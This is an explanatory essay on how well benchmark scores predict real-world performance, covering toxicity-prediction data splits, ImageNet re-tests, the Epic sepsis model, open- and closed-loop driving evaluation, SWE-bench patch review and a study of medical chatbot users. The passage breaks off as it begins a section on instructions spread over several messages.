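Chemists in drug research keep moving on to new kinds of molecule, so new compounds differ from old ones. *Benchmarking graph-based models for in-silico toxicity prediction in drug discovery* (Suárez-Barro, Vidal Aguiar and Lama Penín, 2026) tested models that predict whether a molecule is toxic. It used random splits, time splits based on when each molecule was registered or published, and group splits based on core structure. The main measure was the Matthews correlation coefficient, which accounts for true and false positives and negatives and is given here on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

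The model KPGT led on the random split with 47.5, while another model, GeoDILI, scored 40.1. On the time split, their order reversed, with KPGT falling to 34.3 and GeoDILI only to 37.4. The reversal depends on the measure, since KPGT stayed narrowly ahead on the time split by AUC (0.785 to 0.784). All 15 recent models in the main comparison scored lower on the time split than on the random one, but the two rankings correlate at 0.82. The random split separated strong models from weak ones fairly well but was less reliable for identifying the best of the strong models.

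### New test sets for old models

The best-known re-test used ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. For years, researchers had compared image-recognition models on the same set of test photographs from it. Each new model built on ideas that had scored well on that set, so some of the improvement might have been specific to those photographs.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected new photographs, following ImageNet's original procedure as closely as they could, and tested existing models on them. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models stayed in nearly the same order, and each point gained on the old test corresponded to slightly more than a point on the new one. This suggests that years of reusing the old test set did not cause the fall, because reuse should have made the newest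 models lose the most.

Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder. They had asked people whether each photograph matched its label, and models did better on photographs where more people said yes. When the new test used only the photographs with the most agreement, the models scored a little higher than on the original test. A small difference in how researchers select photographs can therefore shift scores by more than ten points without changing the models' ranking much.

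In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) examined whether this pattern held more widely. They trained more than 3,000 models, varying the type of model, its settings, the amount of data and the length of training. They tested each model on data like its training data and on data that differed in some way, then plotted the two accuracies against each other. They stretched both axes near 0% and 100%, where a one-point gain is harder to achieve than in the middle.

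The models fell close to a straight line in many of these plots. Across 219 models, accuracy on the old ImageNet test accounted for 99.6% of the variation in accuracy on the new one. The pattern also appeared in more practical tasks, such as classifying satellite images. Those models were trained on images from 2002 to 2013, and the researchers tested them on images from 2016 to 2018, counting each model's accuracy in the region where it did worst. Accuracy on the ordinary test accounted for 98.4% of the variation in this worst-region accuracy. Other models identified animals in photographs from automatic cameras, and the researchers tested them on cameras not used in training. The figure was 88.1% for models first trained on ImageNet and 53.6% for the others.

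This is strong evidence for the predictive validity of ordinary tests. The models did not scatter widely, although the mathematical limits on how far a score can change between two distributions would have allowed it. Making a model larger or training it for longer moved it along the line, so a developer who raised the ordinary score usually raised the score on the other distribution too.

The line predicts large differences between models better than small ones. Miller and colleagues included models ranging from simple older methods to the best neural networks, and a wide range of quality makes any correlation look stronger. A buyer choosing among three leading models that score within a point of one another may find that their ranking changes on new data.

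### When a better score predicts a worse result

One medical dataset was an exception to this pattern. The models had to detect breast cancer in images of tissue, and the second test used samples from a hospital that had supplied none of the training data. Hospitals stain and photograph tissue differently. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy at the hospitals that supplied the training data varied widely at the new one, from 95% to about 50%, which is no better than guessing. The spread remained when they averaged each model's results over ten training runs. Training on deliberately altered images reduced but did not eliminate it.

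In that dataset, the ordinary score was a poor guide to performance at the new hospital. Under some conditions, models with higher ordinary scores can do worse in a new setting. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the Wrong Line* that wrong labels in the training data, combined with nuisance features (details that have no bearing on the right answer), can be enough to cause this.

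Suppose a few healthy tissue samples are mislabelled "tumour". The cells don't explain these labels, so a model that fits them must rely on irrelevant details, such as the exact shade of the stain, and it ends up giving small weights to many of them. In an invented example, the real signs of disease add 1 to the score of a tumour sample and subtract 1 from the score of a healthy one, and each of 100 irrelevant details has a weight of 0.02. The model calls any sample with a total above zero a tumour.

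At the familiar hospitals, these features vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, so they mostly cancel out. They typically move the total by about 0.2, too little to change many answers. Suppose a different stain at the new hospital shifts every nuisance feature by 1 in the direction of its weight. Together, these features now add 2 to every total, so healthy samples score about +1 instead of −1, and the model calls them all tumours. If half the samples are healthy, its accuracy is about 50%.

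Longer training can improve a model's use of the real signs while making it fit more of the wrong labels. Its score at the familiar hospitals then rises as its score at the new one falls. Sanyal and colleagues found that more training data does not necessarily fix this and can make it worse. The reversal happens only if the shift lines up with the model's weights. If the new stain raised some features and lowered others at random, the effects would again mostly cancel out.

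Work since 2025 has questioned how reassuring the straight lines are. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) studied shortcuts, which are features that predict the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere. They worked out when a new test set would expose a model's reliance on a shortcut, and showed that the line disappears under those conditions. Most of the popular test sets they examined still produced a line. A line may therefore mean that the shortcuts still work on the second test, so a developer can't conclude from it that the models don't use shortcuts.

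A line can also hide reversals within a single test set. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025), Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues searched standard test sets for groups of cases where models with higher ordinary accuracy did worse. They found such groups in several widely used test sets, and some groups contained more than half of the test set's cases. Because they searched specifically for reversals, their results show that reversals exist but not how often a user would encounter them. A hospital whose patients resemble one of these groups would still choose a worse model if it followed the overall ranking.

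### A sepsis model in hospital use

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, whose software manages patient records in many American hospitals, built a model that uses those records to warn staff that a patient may be developing sepsis. Epic developed the model on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health-care organisations from 2013 to 2015. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it, though few independent results on its performance were available.

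*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model at the University of Michigan's hospital. The study covered 27,697 adults and 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or about 7%. The researchers compared these outcomes with the scores the model had given before sepsis began.

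Epic had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, but Wong and colleagues found 0.63. At the alert level the hospital used, which was within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 6,971 stays. Only 843 of these involved sepsis, so staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one case. The model missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases, two thirds of the total. It flagged 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not already given timely antibiotics.

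Epic replied that the researchers had not allowed for the tuning a hospital needs to do before it uses the model. This is a partly fair objection to the counts of missed cases and false alarms, because a lower alert level would catch more cases but also raise more false alarms. But changing the alert level would not have raised the AUC, which covers every possible level. Only a change to the model itself, such as retraining it on local patients, could have done that. The study covered only one hospital, though, and results elsewhere may have been better.

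The new place and later years may explain part of the gap, but the two evaluations also defined sepsis differently. Epic identified it partly from billing codes, while Wong and colleagues relied largely on clinical criteria. The model also used doctors' orders for antibiotics as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so the model could be scored as correct for a warning that gave staff no new information. Testing it on later patients or in another hospital would not have exposed this fault if the testers had used Epic's scoring method.

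Epic released a revised version in 2022. According to the news site STAT, the company adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins, made the model less dependent on antibiotic orders and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients before using it. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) re-tested the original model on more than 77,000 stays at the same hospital. When they counted only predictions made before doctors had shown signs of suspecting sepsis, the model did about as well as guessing.

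Local training may help with differences between hospitals, but it produces a different model in each one. Epic's original figures and Michigan's therefore don't show how well a hospital's own version works. Each hospital has to test its version on patients who arrive after the training data ends, and count only the warnings that come early enough to change their treatment.

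## Driving systems scored on recordings and on the road they create

Recordings of human drivers are a weak test of a driving system because they stay the same however the system steers. On the road, its steering changes what it sees next, so errors can compound in ways the recordings can't show. Old hospital records are a stronger test of a sepsis model, because the hospital only needs to count how often its predictions were right.

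In open-loop evaluation, a tester gives the system a few moments of recorded driving, and the system plans a path for the next few seconds. Its score is usually the mean distance between points on that path and where the human driver was at the same times.

In closed-loop evaluation, the system drives a simulated car, and the simulator computes the car's next sensor readings from where it has gone. Many researchers use CARLA, an open-source simulator of city driving. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the scoring rule of Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short CARLA routes. A car's score on a route is the percentage it completes, multiplied by a penalty for each infraction. The penalty is 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. A car that finishes the route but hits a vehicle and runs a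 red light scores 100 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 42. The driving score is the average over all routes.

Path error can rank a plan that crashes above one that is safe, as in this invented example. A car is travelling at 10 metres a second towards a parked van that sticks out into the lane. The human driver moves over and, three seconds later, passes the van with 0.5 metres to spare. Systems A and B each plan those three seconds, with a point every half-second. System A keeps almost straight, so its points lie 0, 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8 metres to the van's side of the human's path. It hits the van, with a mean error of 0.3 metres. System B steers as the human did but drives one metre a second slower, so it falls another half-metre behind at each point. It passes the van safely, but its mean error is 1.75 metres.

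Many researchers also check whether the planned path overlaps the recorded position of a vehicle or pedestrian. This check would catch system A's mistake, but not a crash that happens after the plan ends or depends on how another driver reacts.

### A network that saw no images

In 2023 the usual open-loop test for driving systems was nuScenes, a dataset of 1,000 scenes recorded mainly in Boston and Singapore. *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (Zhai, Feng and colleagues, 2023) used it to test a small network that received no camera images. The network's input was 21 numbers: the car's position and heading in the last four frames, its current velocity and acceleration, and a command to turn left, turn right or go straight.

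The network's mean path error was 0.29 metres, about 20% lower than the 0.37 metres of VAD-Base, the most accurate camera-based system in the comparison. VAD-Base had a slightly lower collision rate, 0.14% against 0.19%, but Zhai and colleagues noted that this was a difference of two or three of the 4,819 test samples. They called their network an impractical toy that could not drive on a real road, and presented its score as a reason to doubt the test.

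A car's present motion largely determines where it will be in three seconds, unless the driver turns or changes speed. In nearly 70% of the nuScenes training data, the car's heading changed by less than 0.2 radians, or about 11 degrees. Given only the car's past positions and headings, the network had an error of 0.97 metres. Adding acceleration reduced the error to 0.49 metres, and adding velocity reduced it to 0.35. Adding the command reduced it to 0.29, partly because researchers derive the command from the recording. The command is "left" if the human driver ends up more than two metres to the left within three seconds, so it reveals part of the path the network has to predict. VAD-Base also received the command, so the command does not explain the network's lead.

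The collision check was also flawed, because it divided the scene into half-metre squares and counted a square as occupied if an obstacle covered part of it. It flagged collisions in about 2% of the human drivers' paths, though none of the drivers had hit anything.

### What the car's own speed and heading hide

In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) removed the past positions from the network's input because a human driver had produced them. Their version's only inputs were the driving command and the car's speed, acceleration and heading. They scored it and several camera-based systems with the same code, and added a measure of how often a planned path crosses the edge of the road.

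| System | Path error (m) | Collisions (%) | Crosses road edge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion-only network | 0.35 | 0.37 | 2.93 |
| VAD-Base, given the car's motion | 0.37 | 0.33 | 2.47 |
| UniAD, given the car's motion | 0.46 | 0.37 | 1.59 |
| Straight on at current speed | 0.83 | 1.08 | 8.62 |
| UniAD, images only | 1.03 | 0.77 | 1.93 |
| VAD-Base, images only | 1.25 | 1.09 | 3.82 |

A rule that always drives straight ahead at the current speed had a lower path error than either camera-based system had without motion data. Straight driving makes up 73.9% of nuScenes. But the rule crossed the edge of the road more than four times as often as UniAD. The motion-only network also crossed it more often than UniAD and VAD-Base did when those two had motion data.

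Li and colleagues then fed VAD-Base blank images. It could no longer detect anything around it, but its path error rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres. When they instead halved the speed value it received, the error rose to 3.19 metres. A developer who tracked only path error would have missed most of the effect of blank images on safety, because they also raised collisions from 0.33% to 0.54% and road-edge crossings from 2.47% to 3.71%.

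Training a system to recognise the map had a similar hidden benefit. It raised the collision rate of one of Li and colleagues' own systems from 0.40% to 0.91% on straight stretches, but cut it from 2.25% to 0.78% on turns. The average got worse because only 13% of the test scenes were turns. At these rates, map training lowers the overall collision rate if turns make up more than about 26% of driving, as they might well for a taxi in a city centre but would not for a lorry on a motorway.

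A test can still be exploited after a measure is added. UniAD includes an optional step that shifts its planned path away from other road users. This reduced collisions from 0.62% to 0.51% but raised road-edge crossings from 1.72% to 7.83%. The road-edge measure, in turn, can reward staying almost still. When Li and colleagues set VAD-Base's speed input to zero, it planned almost no movement and crossed the edge half as often.

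Published path errors are also hard to compare, because researchers average them in two ways. Some average the errors at one, two and three seconds. Others first average all the points up to each of those times, which gives more weight to the early, easier ones. *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) uses the first, stricter method and reports an error of 1.22 metres for VAD-Base without motion data in its planner. Li and colleagues report 0.72 metres for the same system.

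Researchers still report path errors on nuScenes. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a survey by Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), lists them for 12 recent systems, most of them built on large models that process images and language. Only two have an error below the 0.29 metres that a network without camera input reached in 2023, although the errors may have been averaged differently.

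### Equal errors and unequal driving

Five years before the nuScenes result, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) measured how well a model's errors on recordings predict how well it drives, in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*. They trained 45 models to steer a car from camera images in the CARLA simulator, varying the training data, network size and training method. At several stages of training, they measured each model's steering error on recorded drives and its success in 25 trips through the simulated town.

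In an unfamiliar town and unfamiliar weather, the absolute correlation between mean squared steering error and success was only 0.39. This figure covers only the better half of the models, and a narrower range of quality usually weakens a correlation.

Two of the models had similar steering errors, but one completed most of its trips while the other crashed on every trip, usually because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction. A large error during a turn lasts only a moment, so it hardly affects an average over a long recording. The direction of the errors also matters, because a car that steers slightly too far left and then right weaves along its lane, while one that always errs to the left eventually leaves it.

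The correlation rose to 0.77 when Codevilla and colleagues added images from two cameras pointing 30 degrees to either side, which show roughly the view from a car that has turned away from the correct direction. Changing the error measure also raised the correlation, even with the forward camera alone. It was 0.61 for the plain average of the errors, which gives large mistakes less weight than squaring does, and 0.64 for the share of frames in which the error was large relative to the correct steering angle.

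They also tested how well these measures would help a developer choose between models. They compared models that differed in one respect, such as the amount of training data, and checked in two towns whether the model with the lowest error also drove best. The model with the lowest squared error drove best in 6 of 12 comparisons, and a random choice would have been right in about five. The model with the lowest error on the relative measure drove best in 10. Some of this advantage may be luck, because the researchers tried several measures on the same models and each success rate came from only 25 trips.

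### Composite scores and a handful of systems

A composite score can correct system A's advantage in the van example without a simulator that responds. NAVSIM, a benchmark of real recordings, takes a system's plan for the next four seconds, moves the car along it while the other traffic follows the recording, and calculates

no collision × stays on the road × (5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort + 5 × progress) / 12

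Each part ranges from 0 to 1. The collision term counts only collisions that are the car's fault, and if a collision is serious enough to set that term to zero, the whole score is zero. System A would therefore score zero, and system B would lose a little for slow progress. The formula penalises excessive caution less severely, since a plan that makes no progress but is otherwise perfect still scores 7/12, or 0.58. Yang and colleagues class the original NAVSIM as an open-loop test because the traffic does not react and the system plans only once.

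Wang and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between published open-loop results and driving scores on Bench2Drive, where other traffic does react. A useful error measure should correlate negatively with driving score, because lower error should go with better driving. A correlation of −1 would mean that one ranking exactly reversed the other. Path error had a correlation of −0.36 with a p-value of 0.43, meaning that a correlation at least this strong would occur 43% of the time if the two were unrelated. The NAVSIM composite had a correlation of 0.90 with a p-value of 0.002.

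The study has composite scores for eight systems and path errors for seven, but only three systems are in both groups. The reported correlation for path error is −0.36, but the seven pairs of figures printed in the paper give −0.14. Without one old system that has a very large path error, they give +0.37. Even if −0.36 is right, a standard approximation puts the 95% interval for seven systems at about −0.9 to 0.5. Path error could therefore be useless, or nearly as good a guide as the composite score, whose interval runs from about 0.5 to 1. The driving score also treated slow driving differently in the two comparisons.

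Three other systems in Yang and colleagues' survey have scores on both benchmarks. Adding them to the eight lowers the composite's correlation from 0.90 to about 0.63. One of them, EvaDrive, has the highest composite score of the eleven but the seventh-highest driving score. These figures may come from different versions of the same system, a mismatch that Wang and colleagues tried to exclude from their own data.

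Eight systems are also too few to show which parts of the composite matter. Several simpler formulas matched the full composite's correlation of 0.90 with driving score. Progress alone had a correlation of 0.83. Collision avoidance alone had a correlation of 0.45, perhaps because all eight systems scored between 97.8 and 99.5 out of 100 on it.

The SafeDrive system came third on the composite but fifth in driving score. Wang and colleagues attribute this to its caution, which they say led to penalties for driving too slowly. That is doubtful, because they reported that SafeDrive had the third-best progress score of the eight systems, ahead of two that beat it on Bench2Drive, and the version of the driving score they used for this comparison leaves out the penalty for slow driving.

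The composite is least informative about today's leading systems. Of the 21 systems with an original NAVSIM score in Yang and colleagues' survey, 19 lie within three points of one another, whereas the 0.90 correlation was calculated from eight systems whose scores spanned ten points. The same model's driving score can also differ by about five points between runs.

### The case for open-loop tests

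Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DriveE2E*, argue that the problem with the nuScenes result came more from the recordings than from open-loop testing. They recorded traffic at 15 intersections in Beijing with roadside cameras. From these recordings they chose 800 varied scenes, including U-turns, yellow lights and encounters with cyclists, and rebuilt them in the CARLA simulator. They trained five systems on half of the scenes and tested each one on another quarter, both open-loop and closed-loop.

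| System | Path error (m) | Routes completed successfully (%) | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAD | 0.89 | 35.0 | 62.3 |
| MomAD | 0.98 | 29.6 | 61.0 |
| UniAD | 1.08 | 47.0 | 77.6 |
| TCP | 2.56 | 10.0 | 48.5 |
| Motion-only network | 8.36 | 1.0 | 29.0 |

Among the systems with a reported path error, the motion-only network came last in both tests. Path error also separated the three strongest systems from the two weakest, but VAD, which had the lowest error, was not the best driver. UniAD completed more routes successfully and had a driving score 15 points higher. One variant of TCP, for which Yu and colleagues report no path error, had a slightly lower driving score than the motion-only network.

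More varied driving may not fully explain the network's collapse. Its error after one second was 4.98 metres. In one second, emergency braking moves a car only about four metres from where it would otherwise have been, so a network given the car's speed should seldom be so far off. The network may also have learned poorly from the 400 training scenes. If so, its last place shows that open-loop tests can detect a poorly trained system, but not that they would detect a well-trained one that doesn't use its cameras.

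Open-loop scores are probably more reliable for comparing versions of one system than for comparing rival systems. Wang and colleagues cite work by Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, on models of the same design with different amounts of data and computing power. As the models' open-loop error fell, their closed-loop failures also fell along a regular curve, but this relation did not hold between different designs.

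Open-loop tests are also fast and give the same result each time. Closed-loop testing took between 30 and 104 seconds per scene in Yu and colleagues' experiment, and simulator results vary from run to run. Open-loop tests are therefore useful for rejecting weak systems before running closed-loop tests on the rest.

### What simulators leave out

A simulator lets a car's actions change what it sees, but other road users may still not react to the car. In Yu and colleagues' closed-loop test, every other vehicle follows its recorded track. If the test car stops where the original car kept moving, the recorded car behind will not brake for it. Yu and colleagues chose this method because existing models of reacting drivers can behave erratically at busy intersections. A simulator with reacting traffic is only as realistic as its model of drivers. Human proxy models in Overcooked have the same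 limitation.

A simulation rebuilt from one car's cameras also lacks any road user who was hidden from that car, such as a cyclist behind a bus. To imitate this, Yu and colleagues removed road users that the test car's cameras had not recorded. VAD's driving score rose from 62.3 to 65.9 and UniAD's from 77.6 to 78.5, while TCP's fell from 48.5 to 46.7. The changes are small and may partly reflect noise, but a scene without hidden traffic can be easier than the real one.

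Simulated images differ from real ones, so a system that recognises CARLA's pedestrians may be worse at recognising real pedestrians. Newer simulators generate more realistic images from real recordings, and the second version of NAVSIM does this on a small scale. After a system makes its first plan, NAVSIM gives it artificial images of the scene that depend on what it did. This tests, to a limited extent, whether the system can recover from its own choices, without requiring a full simulation.

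Bench2Drive's scenes are also a selection, designed by hand, and developers can adapt their systems to them. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites Fail2Drive, a benchmark that pairs familiar scenes with altered versions. Strong systems did much worse on the altered versions. Even if a system drove 220 routes without a collision, the 95% upper bound on its collision rate would be about one in 73 routes, which is far too weak a guarantee for a car on public roads.

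The scoring rule also involves a value judgement. Under Bench2Drive's penalties, a car that finishes every route but hits a pedestrian on one route in ten gets a driving score of 95. A car that commits no infractions but stops after 90% of every route gets 90. Few cities would prefer the first car, yet it ranks higher, and a more realistic simulator would not change that.

Tests on real roads could show how much these omissions matter. Yang and colleagues found that several recent papers report such tests, but they use different vehicles, sensors, routes and measures. A buyer therefore can't use them to check whether the system that scores higher in the simulator also drives better on the road.

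## Language models judged by tests, by experts and by users

A language model's work is easier to check than a driving system's behaviour outside a simulator, which has to be tested with a real car on a real road. Automated tests can run the code a model writes, experts can review that code, and members of the public can try to use the model's advice. Researchers have checked some models in more than one of these ways, which shows how closely the automated tests agree with the other checks.

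### How SWE-bench marks a patch

SWE-bench, a benchmark from 2023, tests whether a model can fix faults in real software. Its tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects. When someone reports a problem (an issue) in one of these projects, a programmer may submit a patch, which is a set of changes to the code. The project's maintainers review the patch and merge it if they are satisfied. In each task, the model gets the text of an old issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and has to write its own patch.

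The benchmark then runs two sets of tests that the model cannot see. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the fault is fixed. The other passed before and should still pass, which checks that the patch hasn't broken anything else. A patch counts as correct only if it passes every test. The tests that check the fix came with the original programmer's patch, so their author had one particular solution in mind.

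In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers check 1,699 SWE-bench tasks for unfair tests and unclear descriptions, and released 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. Developers have widely used it to compare coding models, but it tests a narrow range of work. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that nearly half the tasks come from a single project and 87% are bug fixes. The engineers thought an experienced programmer could finish about nine in ten of the tasks within an hour.

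### Patches that pass the tests but fail review

In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, published a study of what maintainers think of patches that pass tests. It recruited four active maintainers from three of the 12 projects to review 296 patches by five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. Without knowing who had written each patch, the maintainers decided whether they would merge it and gave a reason if they would not.

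Maintainers judge patches partly by taste, so they reject some good ones. To measure this, METR mixed in 47 patches by human programmers that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore treated 68% as a perfect score and divided each model's merge rate by it. If maintainers would merge a model's patches for 34% of tasks, its corrected rate is 34 / 68, or 50%. The test scores needed no correction, because every human patch passes the tests.

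On average, the models' merge rates were 34.9 percentage points below their test scores, or 24.2 points below after correcting for the maintainers' strictness with human work. These gaps imply that the average model passed the tests on about 58% of tasks and wrote a mergeable patch for about 23%, or 33% after the correction. By this calculation, the maintainers would have rejected about 42% of the patches that passed, even after the correction. METR puts the share at roughly half.

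The correction relies on only 47 patches, and METR's margins of error leave out the uncertainty this adds. A 95% interval for the human merge rate is about 54% to 80%, which would put the rejected share between 27% and 51%. The maintainers may also have accepted some of the human patches because they recognised them from their own projects. If so, the true rejected share is lower than 42%.

Many patches were rejected for poor code quality, such as long-winded code or a style that ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere in the project, and some did not fix the reported problem, although they had passed every test. The reasons differed between models. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on 60 tasks and its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on 51, but the maintainers accepted hardly any more patches from Opus 4. Most of the newer model's additional passing patches were badly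 written.

METR also expressed both results as time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a human programmer would need for tasks that the model succeeds at 50% of the time.

| Model | Time horizon by tests (minutes) | Time horizon by maintainers (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 | 2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 | 4 |
| GPT-5 | 39 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 | 8 |

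The same model comes first in both columns, but GPT-5 drops from second place to joint last. METR found its code substantially lower in quality than the Anthropic models' code. These estimates are rough because SWE-bench has few long tasks. METR considers only the overall gap between the columns reliable, and the order within the second column could easily be due to chance.

The agents also had only one attempt and no feedback, whereas a programmer normally revises a patch after reviewers comment on it. METR therefore does not claim that the models cannot write mergeable code, and expects that better prompting could remove many of the faults. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, Joel Becker, one of the researchers, commented that AI abilities double every three to six months, so even a tenfold gap closes quickly. That holds only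 if merge rates keep pace with test scores. In METR's data, merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but most of this difference disappeared when METR included only models that had been the best available at their release.

### Correct patches that fail the tests

METR assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests. It checked 31 failed patches for 27 issues and found a valid patch for only one issue. These patches were not a random sample, and the assumption is probably wrong much more often for the hardest tasks.

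OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of those audited, about 82 tasks or 16% of the whole benchmark. Brand and Denain had estimated in June 2025 that 5% to 10% of the benchmark's tasks were invalid.

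In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required the fix to be written in a particular way. One test loads a function called "get_annotation", a name the original programmer chose and the issue never mentions, so a patch that solves the problem with a function of any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for work that the task didn't describe. For example, one original patch fixed three issues and its tests check all three, but the task describes only the last.

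A model that wrote a correct patch for every task but failed all 82 faulty ones would score about 84%. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before the audit, which left little room to improve without passing faulty tasks. A model can pass a faulty task if it has seen the solution. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, it recalled a setting from the project's later release notes that the tests required but the issue did not. OpenAI then had another model question GPT-5.2 and models from Anthropic and Google about the tasks, and all three reproduced original fixes or details of the task text from memory.

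This kind of fault can change a ranking. If two models write equally good code but one has memorised more of these public projects, only that model will guess the hidden names, so it will score higher. It would not have this advantage on a company's private code.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its 731 public tasks are broken. An automated review with a final human check found faults in 27.4% of the tasks, and a separate review by five engineers per task found them in 34.1%. Again, many tests were too strict or checked unstated requirements. The engineers also judged that the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks was weak tests, which let an incomplete fix pass.

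The best model had reached 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro. It failed fewer than 20% of the tasks, so if 30% of them are broken, it must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Weak tests could explain some of these passes, and lucky guesses or memorised solutions could explain others.

OpenAI has an interest in blaming benchmarks for its models' failures, but it also reported errors that inflate the models' scores and published examples that any programmer can check. Its audits and METR's study are compatible because they concern different patches. A score on these benchmarks leaves out some correct work, mainly on the hardest tasks, and includes a good deal of work that no maintainer would merge. The two errors partly cancel out in the average, but a buyer can't assume they do so equally for every model.

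### Medical advice with and without a user

Unlike maintainers, who are experts and can recognise a bad patch, someone who asks a chatbot about a headache usually can't judge the answer and may not know which symptoms to mention. Bean, Payne and colleagues tested how much this matters in a study of 1,298 adults in the UK, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026).

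Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions, such as gallstones and pneumonia, and revised them until they agreed which of five levels of care, from self-care to calling an ambulance, was right for each. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain each scenario. The researchers then randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. People in the control group could use whatever they normally would at home, and most used a search engine or a health website. Participants read a scenario as if it were happening to them, chose a level of care and named the conditions they had considered. Each group gave 600 responses.

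The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. The table compares these results with what the models suggested in conversations with participants.

| Measure | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right level of care, model alone | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Relevant condition named, model alone | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Relevant condition named by the model in conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |

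Participants who used a chatbot named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, whichever model they used. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming one, which would mean a success rate of about 47% if a third of the chatbot users succeeded. No chatbot group differed significantly from the control group in choosing the level of care, and about 43% of all answers were right.

Information went missing at two points. First, participants left out symptoms. Of the 30 conversations Bean and colleagues read closely, 16 began with an incomplete description, although some participants added details later. Second, participants often did not use the right suggestion when they got it. The models mentioned 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, of which only 34% were relevant, and participants were barely better than chance at picking the relevant ones. The models also gave inconsistent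 advice. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

The models' ranking also changed at each stage. Llama 3 was best at naming conditions without users, and Command R+ was worst. In conversation with users, Command R+ named a relevant condition most often, but its users listed the fewest relevant conditions in their answers. Most of these differences are within the margins of error. A hospital choosing between the three could not have relied on the models' results without users to find the one that helped patients most.

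Exam scores were no better at predicting how users would do. Bean and colleagues selected 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark of medical licensing questions. For some scenarios, a model answered more than 80% of the questions correctly while fewer than 20% of its users gave the right answer. Across scenarios, the exam scores were largely unrelated to the users' results.

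Simulated patients, the medical counterpart of the human proxy models in Overcooked, were little better at predicting how real people would do. The researchers had GPT-4o play the patient in 300 conversations. It chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did. The simulated patients also varied much less than real people. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose correctly or all ten chose wrongly.

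The simulations also poorly predicted which scenarios people would find hard. When simulated patients using GPT-4o did 10 points better at choosing the level of care in one scenario than in another, real users did only about 3 points better. For naming conditions, simulated and real scores were unrelated. The margins of error are wide because there were only ten scenarios per model. Because the comparison is between scenarios, it also doesn't show whether simulated patients could correctly rank a larger number of models.

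The participants were imagining symptoms, and someone in real pain might describe them more fully or less clearly. The trial took place in late 2024, so it does not show how people would do with current models. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks, but think it is unclear whether users would benefit. More knowledge could hardly have helped with naming conditions, because the models alone were already correct about 95% of the time. A newer model might do better by asking about symptoms the user left out or by suggesting fewer wrong conditions.

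### Instructions spread over several messages

Leaving out details also causes trouble in simpler tasks. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split each of 600 instructions from existing benchmarks into pieces. The instructions covered six kinds of task, including writing Python functions, querying databases and summarising documents.

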